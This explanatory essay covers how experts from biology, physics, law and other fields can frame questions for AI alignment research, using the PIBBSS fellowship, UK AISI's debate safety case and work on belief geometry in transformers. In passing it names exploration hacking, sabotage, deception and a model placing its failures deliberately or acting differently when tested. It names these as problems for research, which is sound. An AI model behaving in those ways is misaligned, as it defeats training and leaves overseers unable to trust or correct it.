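# The relevance gap: turning expertise from other fields into AI alignment research questions

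## Where outside expertise fails to connect with alignment problems

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue what people actually want from them. Dale and Saad's *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* describes the problem as ensuring that AI systems are "properly aligned with an appropriate set of values". The difficulty already appears in small systems. A 2022 column in Quanta Magazine described a machine that satisfied its stated objectives by always driving backward. Alignment researchers worry about the same kind of failure in systems capable enough to do serious harm.

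Much alignment research, known as prosaic alignment, deals with systems built with present machine-learning methods, in which an algorithm adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network until its outputs score well on some measure. Prosaic alignment includes interpretability, which means explaining what a neural network computes internally. Other researchers work on agent foundations, the theory of what agency, goals and optimisation are, whatever the system consists of. People outside computer science study both kinds of question too. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to work out what networks of cells represent, and philosophers have argued about goals and agency for much longer.

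Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) is a fellowship for researchers from other fields. It began in 2022, and the organisation that runs it is now called Principles of Intelligence. Most fellows have a doctorate or are close to finishing one. Each spends about three months on a project that connects their field to AI safety, usually with an alignment researcher as mentor. By mid-2026, PIBBSS counted over 73 alumni and was seeking applicants from fields as varied as ecology, linguistics and political theory.

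A researcher can do careful work in a programme like this and still produce nothing that an alignment researcher needs. The relevance gap is the distance between good work in one's own field and work that helps answer an alignment question. No programme measures it. The source domain is the field an idea or method comes from, and the target problem is the alignment question it should help answer.

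### The argument from existing intelligent systems

In 2022, alignment researchers wanted to know how AI systems far more capable than any in existence would behave, but they couldn't run experiments on systems that hadn't been built. The case for the PIBBSS fellowship started from this problem. Evolution, brains and human societies already exist, and they display much of what alignment researchers care about, such as learning, goal-directed behaviour and robustness to disturbance. The bet, as *Reflections on the PIBBSS Fellowship 2022* calls it, was that intelligent behaviour follows principles that hold across very different materials, so someone who understands one of these systems well knows something about the others, including future AI systems.

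The most familiar analogy of this sort compares natural selection with training a neural network. Selection favoured organisms that left more offspring, but it produced humans, who want many things besides offspring and invented contraception. Training that favours high scores might similarly produce a network that pursues something other than the score.

The organisers qualified their own argument by warning that researchers have to stay alert to the disanalogies between natural systems and likely AI designs, and they were sceptical of interdisciplinary work for its own sake. An analogy supports an inference only if the two systems do the same job in the respect that matters and the details being ignored make no difference to the behaviour in question. A resemblance does not establish either condition, so searching other fields for promising ideas (domain scanning) yields only candidates.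 Someone must still do the epistemic translation, which means understanding the body of knowledge, finding what in it matters to the target problem and restating that in terms the target field can use. An analogy that breaks down can also teach something if somebody works out where it broke.

### What happened to the 2022 projects

The first PIBBSS cohort gives the most detailed picture of where such transfers succeed. The program received 121 applications and took 20 fellows. About five were philosophers, four came from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three from biology and two from economics, with one chemist and one computational social scientist. Six had almost no earlier exposure to AI risk, and another ten knew of it but had never encountered the technical discussion.

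Afterwards the organisers sorted the projects by the part of alignment they aimed at. All the figures are approximate.

| Target area | Share of portfolio | Fellows | Projects | What the projects dealt with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 25–30% | 5 | 4 | Concepts of agency, optimisation and cognition, including corrigibility (openness to correction) and power-seeking |
| Alignment of complex systems | 20–25% | 4 | 3 | Behaviour of adaptive systems of various types and scales |
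| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 5–10% | 2 | 2 | The workings of sophisticated cognition, and the moral status of digital minds |
| Prosaic alignment foundations | 25–35% | 5 | 5 | Value learning, interpretability, scaling laws, machine deception |
| Socio-technical machine-learning ethics | 10% | 2 | 2 | Effects of current AI on knowledge and society |
| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | 5–10% | 2 | 2 | Machine-learning experiments and engineering with ideas from other fields |

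Agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds together made up about 50–55% of projects. Roughly half of those, or four or five out of nine by the project counts above, gained what the organisers called research momentum. The projects on prosaic alignment foundations varied more. Some gained momentum, but mentors were meaningfully less excited by this group afterwards than by the rest of the portfolio, and success in it correlated strongly with how much machine learning the fellow already knew. The organisers wrote that the experience had changed their view of how hard it is to transfer insights from other disciplines.

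The organisers gave no success rate for the ethics projects or the applied experiments, but their comments on both suggest that even a relevant project can add little. Many people outside the fellowship already work on machine-learning ethics and applied alignment experiments, so someone else might have done the same work anyway. The organisers defended the ethics projects by arguing that philosophically well-grounded work could draw attention to questions the larger field had neglected.

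The strong correlation rests on only five projects and might vanish with a sixth, and the organisers published no coefficient. Nobody assigned fellows to areas at random, so the apparent effect of prior machine learning knowledge may partly reflect something else, such as experience with fast experimental work. "Momentum" was a judgement by organisers and mentors that research was moving. Research can move quickly in a direction that no alignment researcher needs, so the half that gained momentum did not necessarily close the relevance gap.

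Nobody has published a count of irrelevant projects. The 2022 retrospective describes difficulty in transferring insights, but neither it nor the retrospectives on the 2023 and 2024 fellowships include such a count. The organisers judged in 2022 that at least six to ten of the twenty fellows had made interesting progress. The other fellows' projects were not necessarily irrelevant, since a project can stall for many other reasons.

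### Easy transfer, indirect impact

The organisers attribute the pattern to vocabulary. Questions in agent foundations, complex systems and digital minds are mostly of the type that decision theorists, information theorists and cognitive scientists already ask. A philosopher who studies rational choice can talk to an alignment theorist about preferences and agents on the first day. In such cases the fellowship needed to do little more than apply what PIBBSS called "gentle selection pressure" towards questions in the fellow's field that bear on alignment.

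A theory of change is the stated series of steps by which a research result would reduce risk from AI, and for this kind of work the series is long. In the 2023 cohort, for example, Cecilia Wood studied whether milder forms of optimisation would survive in agents that can modify their own utility functions. Even if the answer is a clean theorem, someone must show that trained networks are agents in the theorem's sense, someone else must turn the result into a way of training or testing them, and a developer must adopt it. The organisers described the impact of such research as mostly indirect, and expected it to come through better foresight about AI behaviour and through later work on interpretability or on specifying what a system should do.

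In prosaic alignment, by contrast, people who train models could use a finding about how deception arises during training almost directly. But a biologist or neuroscientist who wants to contribute such a finding usually discovers that the concepts needed to state it don't exist yet.

Evolutionary theory is the organisers' own example. In their view, its application to deep learning was held back by the lack of a much richer understanding of isomorphism, meaning a mapping between two systems that preserves the relations among their parts. Such a mapping is hard to write down in this case. Natural selection acts on a population whose members vary, reproduce and pass on their traits. Gradient descent, the standard way of training a neural network, typically adjusts a single network step by step in whatever direction reduces its error, with no offspring or inheritance. The genome might correspond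 to the network's parameters, or it might correspond to the architecture and training code, with the parameters being more like what an animal learns in its lifetime. A result from population genetics might apply under one reading but not the other, and may well apply under neither.

A project idea that the organisers circulated before the first fellowship shows why this matters. Evolutionary biologists have two explanations of why organisms tolerate so many mutations. One is that robust designs take up more of the space of possible designs, so a blind search is likely to find them. The other is that selection favours robustness because mutations and environmental shocks eliminate fragile organisms. The difference could matter a great deal for training models whose good behaviour holds up under pressure. If the first explanation carries over, ordinary training may find robust solutions unaided,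 but if the second does, developers would have to build the shocks into training. Testing this requires first deciding what counts as a mutation, which could be noise in the gradient, a change in the data, or an edit to the parameters after training. Biology alone cannot settle that. A biologist who knows how networks train can choose one and defend the choice, while one who doesn't is likely to get no further than a metaphor. This is probably a large part of why prior machine-learning knowledge was associated with success.

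Shared vocabulary can also make expertise look easier to transfer than it is. Neuroscientists and interpretability researchers both talk about neurons and representations. But *Retrospective*, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić's account of the 2023 fellowship, quotes a fellow who had learned that methods from computational neuroscience "don't import one-to-one" and that some might yield nothing useful in interpretability. The same fellow still thought that one approach from the field, the geometry of neural populations, deserved a place alongside existing interpretability methods.

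Some transfers into prosaic alignment have worked, at least in one funder's view. *Why I funded PIBBSS* lists Adam Shai's use of computational mechanics in interpretability among its highlights. Computational mechanics is a theory from physics about what an observer must keep track of to predict a process. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, so the theory has an obvious counterpart inside them, and much of the mapping that evolutionary biologists would have to construct already exists. A funder's highlights are not a representative sample, but they suggest that the obstacle depends on the particular theory and target problem, and that categories like "physics" or "biology" are too broad to predict it.

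### The same difficulty in other sciences

These problems also occur outside AI. In *What makes interdisciplinarity difficult?*, MacLeod (2018) observes that researchers studying failed collaborations have mostly blamed institutional factors such as funding rules, peer review and promotion committees. He thinks this leaves out a cognitive obstacle he calls domain specificity. A field's methods, instruments, standards of evidence and tacit know-how depend on one another, and together they suit a narrow class of problems. If researchers change one to accommodate a collaborator, the others may stop working. If MacLeod is right, a fellowship that supplies money, time and an introduction removes only part of the barrier.

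One of his cases comes from a five-year study of two systems biology laboratories, where engineers built mathematical models of cells and relied on molecular biologists for data. The two groups could not judge how much work each other's requests involved or why they mattered. One biologist explained that measuring a single constant for an enzyme would probably take six months, and wanted to know what would come of it. Another described modellers asking for strains of an organism that cannot be grown. Little of the engineers' knowledge of control engineering applied directly, and they had no standard routine for modelling a biological system, so they needed a fresh method for each new set of data. During a graduate degree, they tended to simplify problems they could not solve until they became solvable.

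That last habit could plausibly lead to the relevance gap. A fellow with an important question about deceptive models and three months to work on it is under far more pressure than a doctoral student to shrink the question. Even if each simplification is reasonable, the final problem may no longer bear on the original question. PIBBSS has not reported seeing this, but it describes fellows on the prosaic projects having to build vocabulary before they could start, which closely resembles the situation of MacLeod's engineers.

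His other case fits the organisers' vocabulary explanation less well. Ecologists and economists often find it hard to collaborate, even though they often share mathematical training and their models can look much alike. In a project on restoring Baltic salmon stocks, the fisheries scientists wanted to combine everyone's knowledge in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of variables joined by conditional probabilities. The economists saw no scientific value in it by the standards of their own field, and began contributing only after they had published an analysis done in their usual way. Common terms had hidden a disagreement about what counts as a result, and one fisheries scientist concluded that the economists had "another perception of good science".

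The same could happen in agent foundations. A philosopher and an alignment theorist may mean the same thing by "preference" and still disagree about whether a clearer concept of preference is a finding or a preliminary to one. MacLeod's evidence is limited, since it covers two pairs of fields, neither involving AI, and he says that research on the ecologists and economists is thin. But it is a reason to expect a shared vocabulary to help with the first conversations and not much more.

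### Incentives and who applies

The salmon economists also had to convince their colleagues, and some fellows in PIBBSS's first cohort faced a similar pressure because they still answered to universities or other employers. The organisers reported that these obligations could reduce the time fellows spent on a project and influence its topic, scope and intended output. They suspected that academic incentives had pushed fellows towards paper-like outputs and away from posts on the online forums where alignment researchers debate.

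Both effects can widen the gap, because a topic that suits a journal in the fellow's own discipline may not be the one the mentor needs, and a paper that appears a year later reaches critics too late for them to redirect the work. Projects also go unpublished for other reasons. When a reader asked why the retrospective linked to so little research, the organisers replied that some fellows were continuing their projects, some were checking whether publication might be hazardous, and some projects existed mainly to inform the mentor's own research. A project of this last kind may be highly relevant without producing anything public, so it is hard for outsiders to judge a cohort by its publications.

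Incentives can also work in a more cynical way. In 2021 one of the fellowship's organisers shared a warning from the computational biologist Artem Kaznatcheev under the title *Danger of motivatiogenesis in interdisciplinary work*. Kaznatcheev describes a researcher who tells biologists that a model is interesting as computer science and tells computer scientists that it is biologically realistic. Neither audience knows enough to object, so the paper gets published. Later papers then cite the model as standard, though it was never justified. He proposes that interdisciplinary work should be valuable to each field by that field's own standards. This requirement is slightly too strict for alignment, since a project could help with a target problem without advancing biology. It is enough that the alignment researcher would want the result after setting aside its appeal as biology. Kaznatcheev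 describes a bad habit but gives no data on how common it is, and PIBBSS has reported no instance among its fellows.

Recruitment affects the gap before any project begins. Judging by its 2022 applicants, PIBBSS easily attracted philosophers, physicists and brain scientists, and did passably with biologists and computational social scientists. It did poorly with the theoretical social sciences, which for the organisers meant legal and political theory, institutional economics, political economy and analytical sociology. They called this a missed opportunity. In 2023 most projects still concerned natural rather than social systems, which Nora and Dusan attributed to the contacts they had made in neuroscience, dynamical systems, natural philosophy and evolutionary theory. They still believed there were lessons to learn from social systems.

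The shortage matters because law may be a field where the trade-off between easy transfer and direct impact is weak. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar in the 2023 cohort, worked out how strict liability and punitive damages could make AI developers bear the cost of the risks they create, including risks too large to insure. A tort lawyer needs no new concepts to treat an AI company as a defendant. Liability rules also affect companies' behaviour fairly directly, although courts and legislatures have to adopt them first. One project is limited evidence, but there were too few lawyers and political theorists among the fellows for the 2022 portfolio to show whether the trade-off holds for outside expertise in general or mainly for the natural scientists and philosophers who applied.

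## Turning what an expert knows into an alignment question

Matthew Lutz studied predatory army ants before joining the 2023 PIBBSS cohort. A colony of army ants can carry out a raid that no single ant plans. As Nora and Dusan describe the project, Lutz wanted to know what unexpected capabilities might emerge in groups of language models but not in a single, more powerful model. An expert can reach a question like this by choosing a target problem, scanning for useful source domains, translating what they find, and explaining how a result would change someone's decision. This section uses Lutz's project to illustrate these steps, though the project failures it describes are hypothetical.

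### From target problem to decision

The target problem comes first, because nobody can judge relevance without knowing what the work is for. An ant expert could ask whether a group of language models can do something dangerous that tests of one model would miss. Unlike "What can ants teach us about AI?", that question can be answered wrongly, and the people who run such tests would want the right answer.

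Domain scanning comes next, and it matters most when members of a discipline no longer notice its basic assumptions. An economist choosing between models of growth, for instance, usually chooses among models that all assume rational agents and an economy in equilibrium. Complexity economists dropped both assumptions, with help from physics and psychology. An expert who starts with a field already chosen tends to skip the scan and may never notice that another field fits better. Organisation theory might help more than entomology with Lutz's question, because ants coordinate largely through chemical signals, whereas language models can describe plans to each other in sentences.

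The next step is epistemic translation, which means restating the source material in terms the target field can use. An expert can understand the material and see what matters in it, yet still fail at this step. "Emergence" is a familiar word in both biology and machine learning, but researchers have no experiment to run until someone defines what it means for a group of models to have a capability.

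In non-technical fields the main obstacle is formalisation, which means restating an idea precisely enough to compute with. Nora Ammann's *List of fields/questions for interdisciplinary AI alignment research* calls it the crux of making political thought useful to alignment, and academia supplies very little of it. Knowing that philosophers have argued about justice for centuries doesn't give a computer scientist anything to put into a training objective. Ninell Oldenburg, another 2023 fellow, built a simulation in which agents assume that a population shares a set of unknown rules and infer them by watching who follows and who breaks them. This makes norms something a program can learn, but it leaves out whether they are good, which is probably the question that would interest a political theorist. Anyone who formalises a concept should state what the formal version omits.

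The last step is to write down what claim about AI systems a possible result would support, and which decision or safety argument that claim would change. In the ant example, the result might be that groups of models solve certain tasks that no member solves alone. The claim would be that the agents companies deploy can do the same, and the decision would be to test groups as well as single models before release.

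The link between result and claim breaks if the experiment used small models passing messages in a pattern no company uses. The link between claim and decision breaks if developers already test groups, or if they can't tell from the finding what to test for. Neither problem makes the experiment worse science, so the expert's colleagues are unlikely to notice it. One simple check is to write the chain for the opposite result too. If both results would lead to the same decision, the question needs changing.

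### Starting from the field or from a safety argument

Ammann's list starts with what experts already know. It pairs fields with leading questions, suggesting, for example, that evolutionary biologists might explain how training environments shape an agent and that organisation theorists might offer insights about delegation. Ammann doesn't claim the list is comprehensive, and warns that it is skewed towards fields she happened to come across. The list is useful because it can point to a problem nobody in alignment has posed, but it leaves nearly all of the chain to the reader. For example, linguistics may well help explain the origins of general intelligence, but it is hard to name a decision that would follow from that explanation.

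Other researchers start from the safety case that somebody will eventually have to make, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Nuclear engineers in the United States, for example, must show that a new reactor design has a theoretical frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per year, and the regulator publishes guidance on which analytical methods and approximations they may use. *Toward Safety Case Inspired Basic Research*, a 2024 proposal by PIBBSS researchers, points out that AI has no equivalent science to draw on, but suggests that basic researchers should work towards future safety cases anyway.

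The historian Peter Galison studied how physicists and radio engineers worked together on wartime transmitters. Physicists saw the transmitter as an application of electrodynamics and engineers saw it as an input-output design problem, but both could work on it without adopting each other's way of doing science. Sociologists call this a boundary object. A safety case could be one too. An applied scientist would treat it as something to build, a regulator as a standard to enforce, and a physicist or biologist as a source of questions.

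The proposal also explains why useful work can go unnoticed. Research is legible if applied safety researchers can see why it matters, and oriented if the people doing it are aiming at a safety problem. Much of interpretability is both. Agent foundations is oriented but not very legible to applied scientists, so the proposal recommends translating and distilling it. Research in neuroscience or physics is often neither, so the proposal recommends scouting for researchers and giving them directed support. It also warns that an expert with a poor introduction to safety may end up making AI systems more capable without making them safer.

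The distinction helps with diagnosis, because a clearer write-up will not help a project that was never aimed at a safety problem. However, the 2024 proposal offered little help in finding research questions. It described robust safety cases for advanced AI as still hypothetical and left the details of the cases that would inspire research to later work.

### Splitting a safety claim into problems

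The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) supplied some of those details in 2025. It sketches a safety case for a proposed alignment method, looks for gaps in the case, and tries to restate each gap as a problem in an existing discipline. Its main example is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue before a judge under rules meant to make honesty the winning strategy. A developer relying on debate would have to defend four claims.

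| Claim the developer must defend | An open problem behind it | Fields that could help |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the systems to play the game well | Exploration hacking: a model avoids certain behaviour during training so that training cannot reinforce it | Learning theory, interpretability |
| The game rewards correct answers when played well | A dishonest debater can quickly build an argument that would take an honest one exponentially long to refute; human judges also make systematic errors | Complexity theory, cognitive science |
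| Behaviour stays similar after deployment | Inputs in deployment differ from those in training | Machine learning |
| Being correct most of the time is safe enough | A capable model might choose where its rare failures fall | Learning theory |

An expert who takes up one of these problems starts with most of the chain already worked out. A complexity theorist can work on the exponential refutation problem without understanding the whole safety case, and a proof would bear directly on the second claim. UK AISI thinks there are enough such problems for ten times as many theorists as now work on alignment.

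These problems come from a safety case that relies on debate, so some of this research will be wasted if debate doesn't work. Pfau (2025), in *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, argues that another method of supervising capable systems could replace debate and still require solving the same sub-problems. That seems right for exploration hacking, which threatens any method that depends on training, but much less so for theorems about particular debate rules. One reader of the agenda who did not expect debate to succeed still thought the sub-problems would be broadly useful.

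UK AISI puts such problems to other disciplines through a fund, which *Our priority research areas* limits to two challenges: preventing AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security even when they try to, and designing systems that do not try. One of the best questions, in *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, is for economists. It starts from a 2015 result by Gabriel Carroll, who showed that an employer who doesn't know everything a worker could do should pay a fixed share of output. The proof assumes that nothing the worker might do, such as sabotage, could severely harm the employer. An economist can see at once that this assumption must be dropped for a misaligned AI, because such an AI might cause severe harm. UK AISI therefore asks for the best arrangement when the employer must trade the worker's usefulness against the chance of harm.

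The questions for psychologists are similarly specific. One, in UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, concerns people who audit the actions of AI systems. Nearly everything an auditor sees will be harmless, which makes it hard to stay attentive enough to catch the rare failure. Psychologists could run trials with human auditors to test ways of helping them stay attentive.

The first funding round drew more than 800 applications. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the institute shortlisted 101 and worked with those applicants on their theories of change before expert reviewers chose 60. Some of the chosen projects began in the applicant's own field. For instance, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. They will also check whether a more predictable algorithm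 lets developers steer training towards aligned solutions, which is the step in their plan most likely to fail.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports over £27 million in funding for more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Applications are closed, and UK AISI considered a similar programme unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. The lists of problems are still useful to anyone looking for a research question.

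### Computational mechanics and transformers

Computational mechanics, which one funder highlighted, is an example of how far a theory from another field can be developed toward an alignment question. Physicists developed it to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems. One result is that predicting a process can be harder than generating it, because an observer who knows all the rules must still work out which hidden state the process is in.

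A process has two hidden states. At each step it emits a letter, then stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or switches to the other. The first state emits "a" with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2; otherwise the letter is "b". An observer who sees only the letters starts with a belief of 0.5 that the process is in the first state. After one "a", Bayes' rule raises that belief to (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80. The process may now switch, so the belief about the next step falls to 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second "a" raises it to 0.92, whereas a "b" would have lowered it to 0.42.

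The theory combines both steps in one rule, η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)1). The row vectors η and η′ hold the beliefs before and after the update, and the matrix T(x) holds the probabilities of emitting letter x while moving from each state to every state, including itself. The 1 is a column of ones, so dividing by ηT(x)1 makes the new beliefs add up to one. In the example, T(a) has the rows (0.72, 0.08) and (0.02, 0.18), so the letter a changes the beliefs from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.74, 0.26).

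If a process has two states, an observer's belief about which state it is in can be plotted as a point on a line. With three states, the belief is a point in a triangle, and the beliefs an observer can reach sometimes form a fractal. Researchers therefore predicted that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, should contain a copy of the fractal if they have learned to predict such a process well.

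Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested this on a small transformer trained on a three-state process. The residual stream is a shared channel that the network's components read from and add to (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026), and in this network it held 64 numbers at each position. The researchers used linear regression to look for a plane within those 64 dimensions that matched the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared on it. The fractal emerged gradually during training and also appeared in data left out of the regression. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the pattern collapsed.

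That experiment could not show whether the network stored beliefs or only next-letter probabilities, because in that process each determines the other. The same is true of the two-state example, where the chance that the next letter is "a" is always 0.2 plus 0.6 times the current belief in the first state. So the researchers trained another transformer on a process with 36 distinct beliefs, many of which imply the same next-letter probabilities. This time the pattern was missing from the final layer but present in all the layers taken together. Distances between the network's representations tracked distances between beliefs closely (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but tracked distances between next-letter predictions poorly (0.31).

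Later work refined the theory and moved it closer to real systems. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) examines how attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different positions, modifies the ideal updating rule. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) argues that the 2024 results do not establish that transformers track beliefs when they model natural language, because the hidden process in those experiments dictated the entire toy language.

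*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested six openly available language models that had not been trained for the purpose. The researchers prompted each model with long strings of letters from 40 hidden processes and recovered the correct beliefs from the models' activations, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. Replacing a model's belief with another shifted its predictions towards those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief did not. However, the researchers had picked processes that the models could predict well, and they could not establish whether the extra information in a belief affects anything beyond the next letter.

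The evidence from ordinary text is much weaker. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for similar structures without knowing in advance what the hidden states were. Five of 13 candidates predicted the next word better as a whole than any of their parts did, and none of three randomly assembled controls passed the same test. Only one of the five did well when Levinson used it to steer the model's output, and it appears to track whether a text is in the first or third person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

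The result about networks predicting artificial processes is solid, but there is only preliminary support for the claim that deployed models hold beliefs of this kind about the situations they read about. To make the decision, an auditor would want to read something like a model's belief about whether it is being tested, and grammatical person is very different from that. The auditor would also need evidence that the belief drives what the model does later. UK AISI's fund helped pay for the work by Balcells and colleagues, which suggests that its reviewers consider the unproven steps worth investigating, but a grant is not evidence that those steps are correct.

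### Two shorter routes

Gabriel Weil's proposal to make AI developers liable for the risks they create relies on a legal argument and a claim about how AI companies respond to costs. It needed no theory of what happens inside a network, and it would take effect through a ruling or statute. Even if courts adopt the rule, the claim about companies could still be wrong, because companies racing each other may not respond to a distant penalty.

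Matthew Clarke moved from biomedical research to interpretability in the 2024 cohort. Clarke studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. PIBBSS reports that Clarke found these features do not occur independently, and that their patterns of co-occurrence are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a bell curve. If so, an auditor who reads features one at a time may miss what they represent together.

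PIBBSS credits Clarke's scientific background with bringing methodological rigour to the field, and mentions no biomedical theory that had to be translated. Clarke applied the habits of a careful experimentalist to a question that interpretability researchers already had. By contrast, the 2023 fellow who found that neuroscience methods do not carry over one-to-one was trying to import the methods themselves. For some experts, skill in designing studies may transfer best, and they can skip most of the translation by starting from an alignment problem.

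### When the question changes

All of this assumes that settling the problem early helps, but Moats, Holtrop and colleagues (2025) argue nearly the opposite in *Making problems*. Their team of sociologists, computer scientists, philosophers and others set out to map the field of AI ethics, and later traced four turning points in the project to friction between disciplines. At one, Moats complained that he couldn't make a map of the literature that "works", and a colleague asked what that meant. Moats had been looking for rival camps, while the colleague used maps to find broad patterns. By the end, the team's aim had shifted from describing AI ethics to provoking better arguments within it. They conclude that funders should not promote shared terminology in advance, and should accept that a project may end up addressing a different problem from the one it began with.

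This is one team's account of its own project, with no comparison group, and the team had neither deadlines nor deliverables for most of its members. It does show that an awkward question from an outsider can expose an assumption that everyone else had missed. But a change that satisfies the collaborators can still produce a question that no longer addresses the original problem. Moats and colleagues themselves mention how a project to improve access to government services can turn, without anyone noticing, into one that maximises clicks on a government webpage. For alignment work, the sensible compromise is to let the question change and rewrite the chain whenever it does. If the new question no longer leads to a decision, the expert finds out in time to do something about it. UK AISI's fund allowed for some change of this kind, since it invited proposals on its two challenges even when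 they matched none of its listed problems.

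## Choosing mentors, partners and training

When an expert rewrites a question halfway through a project, somebody has to judge whether the new version still matters to alignment. Few newcomers can do that alone, and the mentors who can are scarce, so fellowships also rely on partners, courses and written reports to help.

### Who supplies the question

Vanessa Kosoy, a mentor in the summer 2026 PIBBSS fellowship, planned to give fellows a list of projects to choose from. All of them belong to Kosoy's research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, which approaches alignment through mathematics. A typical project takes an existing idea from the agenda and explains it more rigorously, perhaps with proofs of some basic results. Fellows stay close to the agenda, and Kosoy knows roughly how hard the projects are because earlier students have finished similar ones. The drawback is that fellows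 apply their skill but use very little knowledge from their own field. Kosoy wanted people who had already proved original theorems, so an ecologist with a new idea about cooperation would probably have found nothing suitable. Fellows also share the mentor's risk, because a project that matters only within one agenda is worth little if that agenda fails.

For its Cape Town fellowship, which runs from November 2026 to February 2027, PIBBSS told applicants that they didn't need a project in mind. After a written application, the organisers used several rounds of interviews to discuss the applicant's interests, develop a proposal and find a mentor. These interviews can reveal that a question is irrelevant before the three months begin. The process seems to work well when the mentor brings a broad interest and the fellow supplies the specifics. One mentor told Nora and Dusan in 2023 that a fellow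 had turned the mentor's "general excitement" about neuroscience and interpretability into several project ideas, then carried out one of the most promising. But interviews are short, and a mentor who knows no neuroscience may not be able to tell whether a well-worded idea is sound.

Pivotal, another research fellowship in London, switched in 2025 to taking applications for named mentors. Applicants can see what a mentor wants before they write anything, but an ecologist still has to guess which mentor could use ecology.

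Some experts can manage without a mentor. The 2023 PIBBSS fellowship had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Most mentors took one fellow, some took two, and a handful of fellows worked unsupervised. The organisers allowed this only when they were excited about the research direction and had enough evidence that the fellow could work independently. They concluded that the arrangement had "essentially worked well". However, they had chosen the fellows most likely to succeed on their own, so this result is a poor guide to how an average fellow would do without a mentor.

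A mentor can also take on too many fellows. The leader of Dovetail, a small agent foundations group, supervised four people on four different projects and couldn't keep up with the technical details of every project. In *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, the leader regrets letting everyone follow their own interests, since some would have been equally happy on a shared project. The leader also estimates that new people need about three months to get up to speed, which is as long as a PIBBSS fellowship. Partly for that reason, the leader extended the Dovetail programme by four months.

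Refine, an incubator that the AI company Conjecture ran in 2022, gave its five participants feedback from the organisers but no mentors of their own. A commenter on Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine* contrasted this with the MATS programme, which matched every newcomer with a mentor. Adam Shimi, who led Refine, wanted it to produce researchers with radically different agendas of their own, and he scored the result as zero out of five. By the end, two participants were pursuing research bets that did not differ radically from established work, and a third was still developing one. A fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt unready to work on alignment directly.

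Shimi blamed Refine's recruitment and training rather than the lack of matched mentors. Refine had advertised mainly to effective altruists and rationalists, so it was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. Shimi also thought it should have selected more strongly for people who could generate their own ideas, learn from mistakes and tolerate the strain of independent research. The programme had spent most of its time on two theoretical topics and on feedback about participants' ideas. Shimi would have preferred to start with a survey of existing research, attempts to find flaws in models of alignment, and exercises such as building a theory of change.

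The late start on those basics meant more work for mentors. Until participants had a deep model of the alignment problem, their mentors had to work out what an idea meant for alignment before helping to improve it. Shimi called this "translation effort". If that's right, early teaching makes mentoring more useful, because mentors can spend more time on the question itself.

Zero out of five is a harsh score for Refine, whose participants wrote about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum and, according to several alignment researchers, finished with a deep understanding of the problem. Shimi was also aiming for originality, which is different from relevance. A matched mentor would probably have made the participants' questions more relevant and their agendas less radical. Refine is therefore weak evidence that mentors close the relevance gap, though Shimi's point about translation still holds.

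### Pairing experts with junior AI researchers

In 2022, 14 mentors supported PIBBSS's 20 fellows. Afterwards PIBBSS considered running part of the programme with less mentoring, and suggested junior AI researchers as one possible substitute, each paired with a fellow. The organisers were tentative about this and expected research without mentors to be hard to do well. A junior researcher can show an ecologist how to train a model and probably has more free time than a senior one. But the junior researcher may not know which questions matter either, so the pair could run an excellent experiment on an unimportant question.

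PIBBSS does not appear to have paired fellows with junior partners, as the organisers' accounts of the 2023 and 2024 fellowships mention no such pairs. George Deane and Giles Howdle shared a project in 2023, on AI systems that represent themselves as having intentions, but both were fellows. In 2024 PIBBSS still listed technical support for experimental work, which a junior partner could have provided, among the things it needed to improve.

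An experiment in medicine tested what happens when somebody introduces researchers to each other. In early 2012, Harvard researchers who wanted a share of $800,000 in medical imaging grants had to attend one of three evening events. Progress in imaging requires knowledge of both the tools and the diseases, and people who have one usually lack the other. For *A Field Experiment on Search Costs and the Formation of Scientific Collaborations*, Boudreau, Brady and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned about 400 participants to rooms of roughly 30 to 40 people for 90 minutes. Half the people in each room stood beside posters while the others walked around, and then they swapped. Each poster stated the researcher's question, why it mattered and what the research needed to succeed, each in no more than 300 characters.

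Among pairs who had been in the same room, 0.28% later applied for a grant together, compared with 0.16% of pairs who had been in different rooms on the same night. The rate was about 75% higher, but the numbers are small. Nineteen pairs from the same room applied together, and the researchers estimated that about eleven would have done so anyway. The effect was significant at the 5% or 10% level, depending on the statistical model, and a joint application may never lead to a finding.

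The meetings also did little to produce unlikely partnerships. Of the 19 collaborating pairs from the same room, 58% worked in the same clinical area, compared with 27% of the collaborating pairs from different rooms. Pairs of an imaging specialist and a clinician made up a little under half of both groups. So the evidence that a brief meeting helps is strongest for people who already have something in common.

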